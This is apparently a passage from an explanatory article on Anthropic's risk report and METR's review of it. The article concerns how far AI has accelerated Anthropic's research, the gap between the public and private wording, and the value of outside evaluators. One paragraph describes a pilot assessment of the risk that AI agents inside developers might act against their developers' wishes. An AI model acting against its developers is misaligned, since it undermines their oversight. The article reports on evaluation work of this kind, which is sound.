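Anthropic had already estimated the speed-up in a risk report covering the period up to 15 July. It published the report on 14 August and disclosed Model 2, which it had no plans to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

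METR read a private version of the report that was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall factor might plausibly have exceeded two. METR used figures in the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

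The public wording accurately summarized Anthropic's best estimate. But a reader could take "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean a factor of 1.3, well short of the threshold, when the private estimate was so close to 2 that small errors could put the true figure on either side.

Anthropic's and METR's factors of two also measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with the same research done without AI, while METR compared Anthropic's recent progress with its progress between March 2024 and October 2025, when AI was already helping a little. Suppose AI made research 10 percent faster in that earlier period. If the pace has since doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, research is now about 1.8 times as fast as it would be without AI. METR's October result is thus close to Anthropic's private July estimate, though most headlines presented it as a discovery.

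In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further after reading the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy. She thinks the company has probably already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

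Sam McCandlish of Anthropic agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up research, though it was hard to determine by how much. He promised, in the statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, that a report in the following weeks would give Anthropic's own analysis, including where the company stands against its safety policy. If that report includes the AECI scores and training dates of the unreleased models, outsiders could at least repeat the calculation behind the factor of 1.9.

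### Access at other laboratories

METR's assessment covers one company, and its estimate for all developers doesn't use comparable internal data from the others. The nearest equivalent is a pilot project with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the project examined the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. Except where the report noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The project shows that several competitors can accept the same evaluator, but it wasn't designed to measure how fast each one was progressing.

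Anthropic has also committed to having outside evaluators work within the company on a continuing basis. McCandlish says this plan is separate from METR's assessment, which began earlier, but that the assessment illustrates the plan's value. Permanent access would help with several weaknesses of an eleven-week visit. Evaluators could record each model's score on the day it finished training, test successive models on the same sample of real work, and check whether last quarter's forecasts came true. They could also ask for experiments in which some teams work without the newest model for a few weeks. Such experiments would provide far better evidence of AI's contribution than a Slack poll.

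If the same evaluators worked at several laboratories, they could test whether Anthropic's acceleration is exceptional. They could publish growth rates without describing the methods behind them, as METR did with its factor of 1.9. The public would still have to trust them on the details, but it could compare figures from more than one company and more than one period.
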